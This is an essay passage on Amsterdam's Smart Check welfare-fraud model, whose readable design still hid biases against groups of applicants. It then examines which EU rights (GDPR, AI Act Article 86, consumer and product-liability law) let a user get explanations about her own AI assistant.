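Amsterdam tried to avoid the usual faults of public systems when it built Smart Check, which flagged welfare applications for city staff to investigate for possible errors or fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the project, following an investigation with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so each input had its own readable curve. It used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, gender and age.

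In tests, the first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The city reweighted the training data, which reduced the difference, and then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The model also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project later that year.

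A reader could have studied every curve without noticing either bias. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model flags anyone with three or more past addresses, a rule that is easy to read and may seem reasonable. If 25 of every 100 honest non-Dutch applicants have moved that often, compared with 10 of every 100 honest Dutch ones, the model wrongly flags the first group two and a half times as often. The curve shows how many points an address adds, but not which people have moved. The city had to count the errors in each group to find the biases.

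This case is a good counterexample to the idea that a readable model will be fair or useful, though it doesn't show that a black box would have done better. It also shows the value of another kind of openness. The city tested its model before relying on it, let journalists examine the results, and stopped when they were poor, without anyone having to sue.

The curves could still have helped an individual applicant. Someone flagged because the city had recorded an old address twice could have found the mistake from her own entries, but she could not have discovered from them that the model treated women worse. Similarly, the user of a privacy assistant can't learn from her own decisions whether it makes more mistakes for people like her, so the vendor has to test for that.

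### Rights against one's own assistant

All these rights are claims against an organisation that makes decisions about someone, so a user who wants an explanation from her own assistant will have trouble invoking them.

| Right | Who has to answer | Why it may not reach a user's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, explanation | An organisation that makes a significant automated decision | Refusing an app's request is rarely significant enough |
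| GDPR, access to data | An organisation that controls personal data | If the assistant runs only on her phone, there may be no such organisation |
| EU and US credit rules | The lender | They cover only credit |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation that uses a high-risk system | Ordinary assistants aren't on the list |

A second obstacle is that Article 86 gives a right against the *deployer*, whoever uses the system under their own authority. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a user who delegates to her own assistant is not a deployer. The company that sold it to her may be only the provider.

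The GDPR offers the user more if the assistant runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor may then have to show her the personal data it holds about her. But in the hiking example, the false entry described a company's server, so the vendor could argue that it isn't personal data about her.

The user might have a better case if the assistant bought something, because a purchase has legal effects. The court's broad interpretation of "decision" in the SCHUFA ruling would also help her. But both rulings concerned credit assessments that one company made for another, so neither settles whether software that acts in a user's name makes a decision about that user.

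The AI Act gives providers some duties towards ordinary users. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026, the provider of a chatbot or virtual assistant has had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This mostly helps the people an assistant writes to, since its user already knows it is AI. Providers must also mark text, images and other content their systems generate, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Neither duty requires a provider to show what the assistant read or why it acted.

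Consumer law fills part of the gap. A 2019 EU directive requires digital services to do what the contract promises, so a user can demand that the vendor fix an assistant that keeps making mistakes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets courts order its maker to disclose evidence. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and lost data, so it would not help a user whose hiking app was wrongly refused.

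A user can also have strong rights against one company and almost none against another over the same mistake. Suppose her assistant applies for a loan for her and enters last year's income, which was lower than her current income, and the lender's software refuses her. In the EU, she can ask the lender which income it used, see that the figure is out of date, and demand a review. But the lender can't tell her why the assistant chose that figure, and none of these rules clearly requires the assistant's vendor to show her which document it came from.
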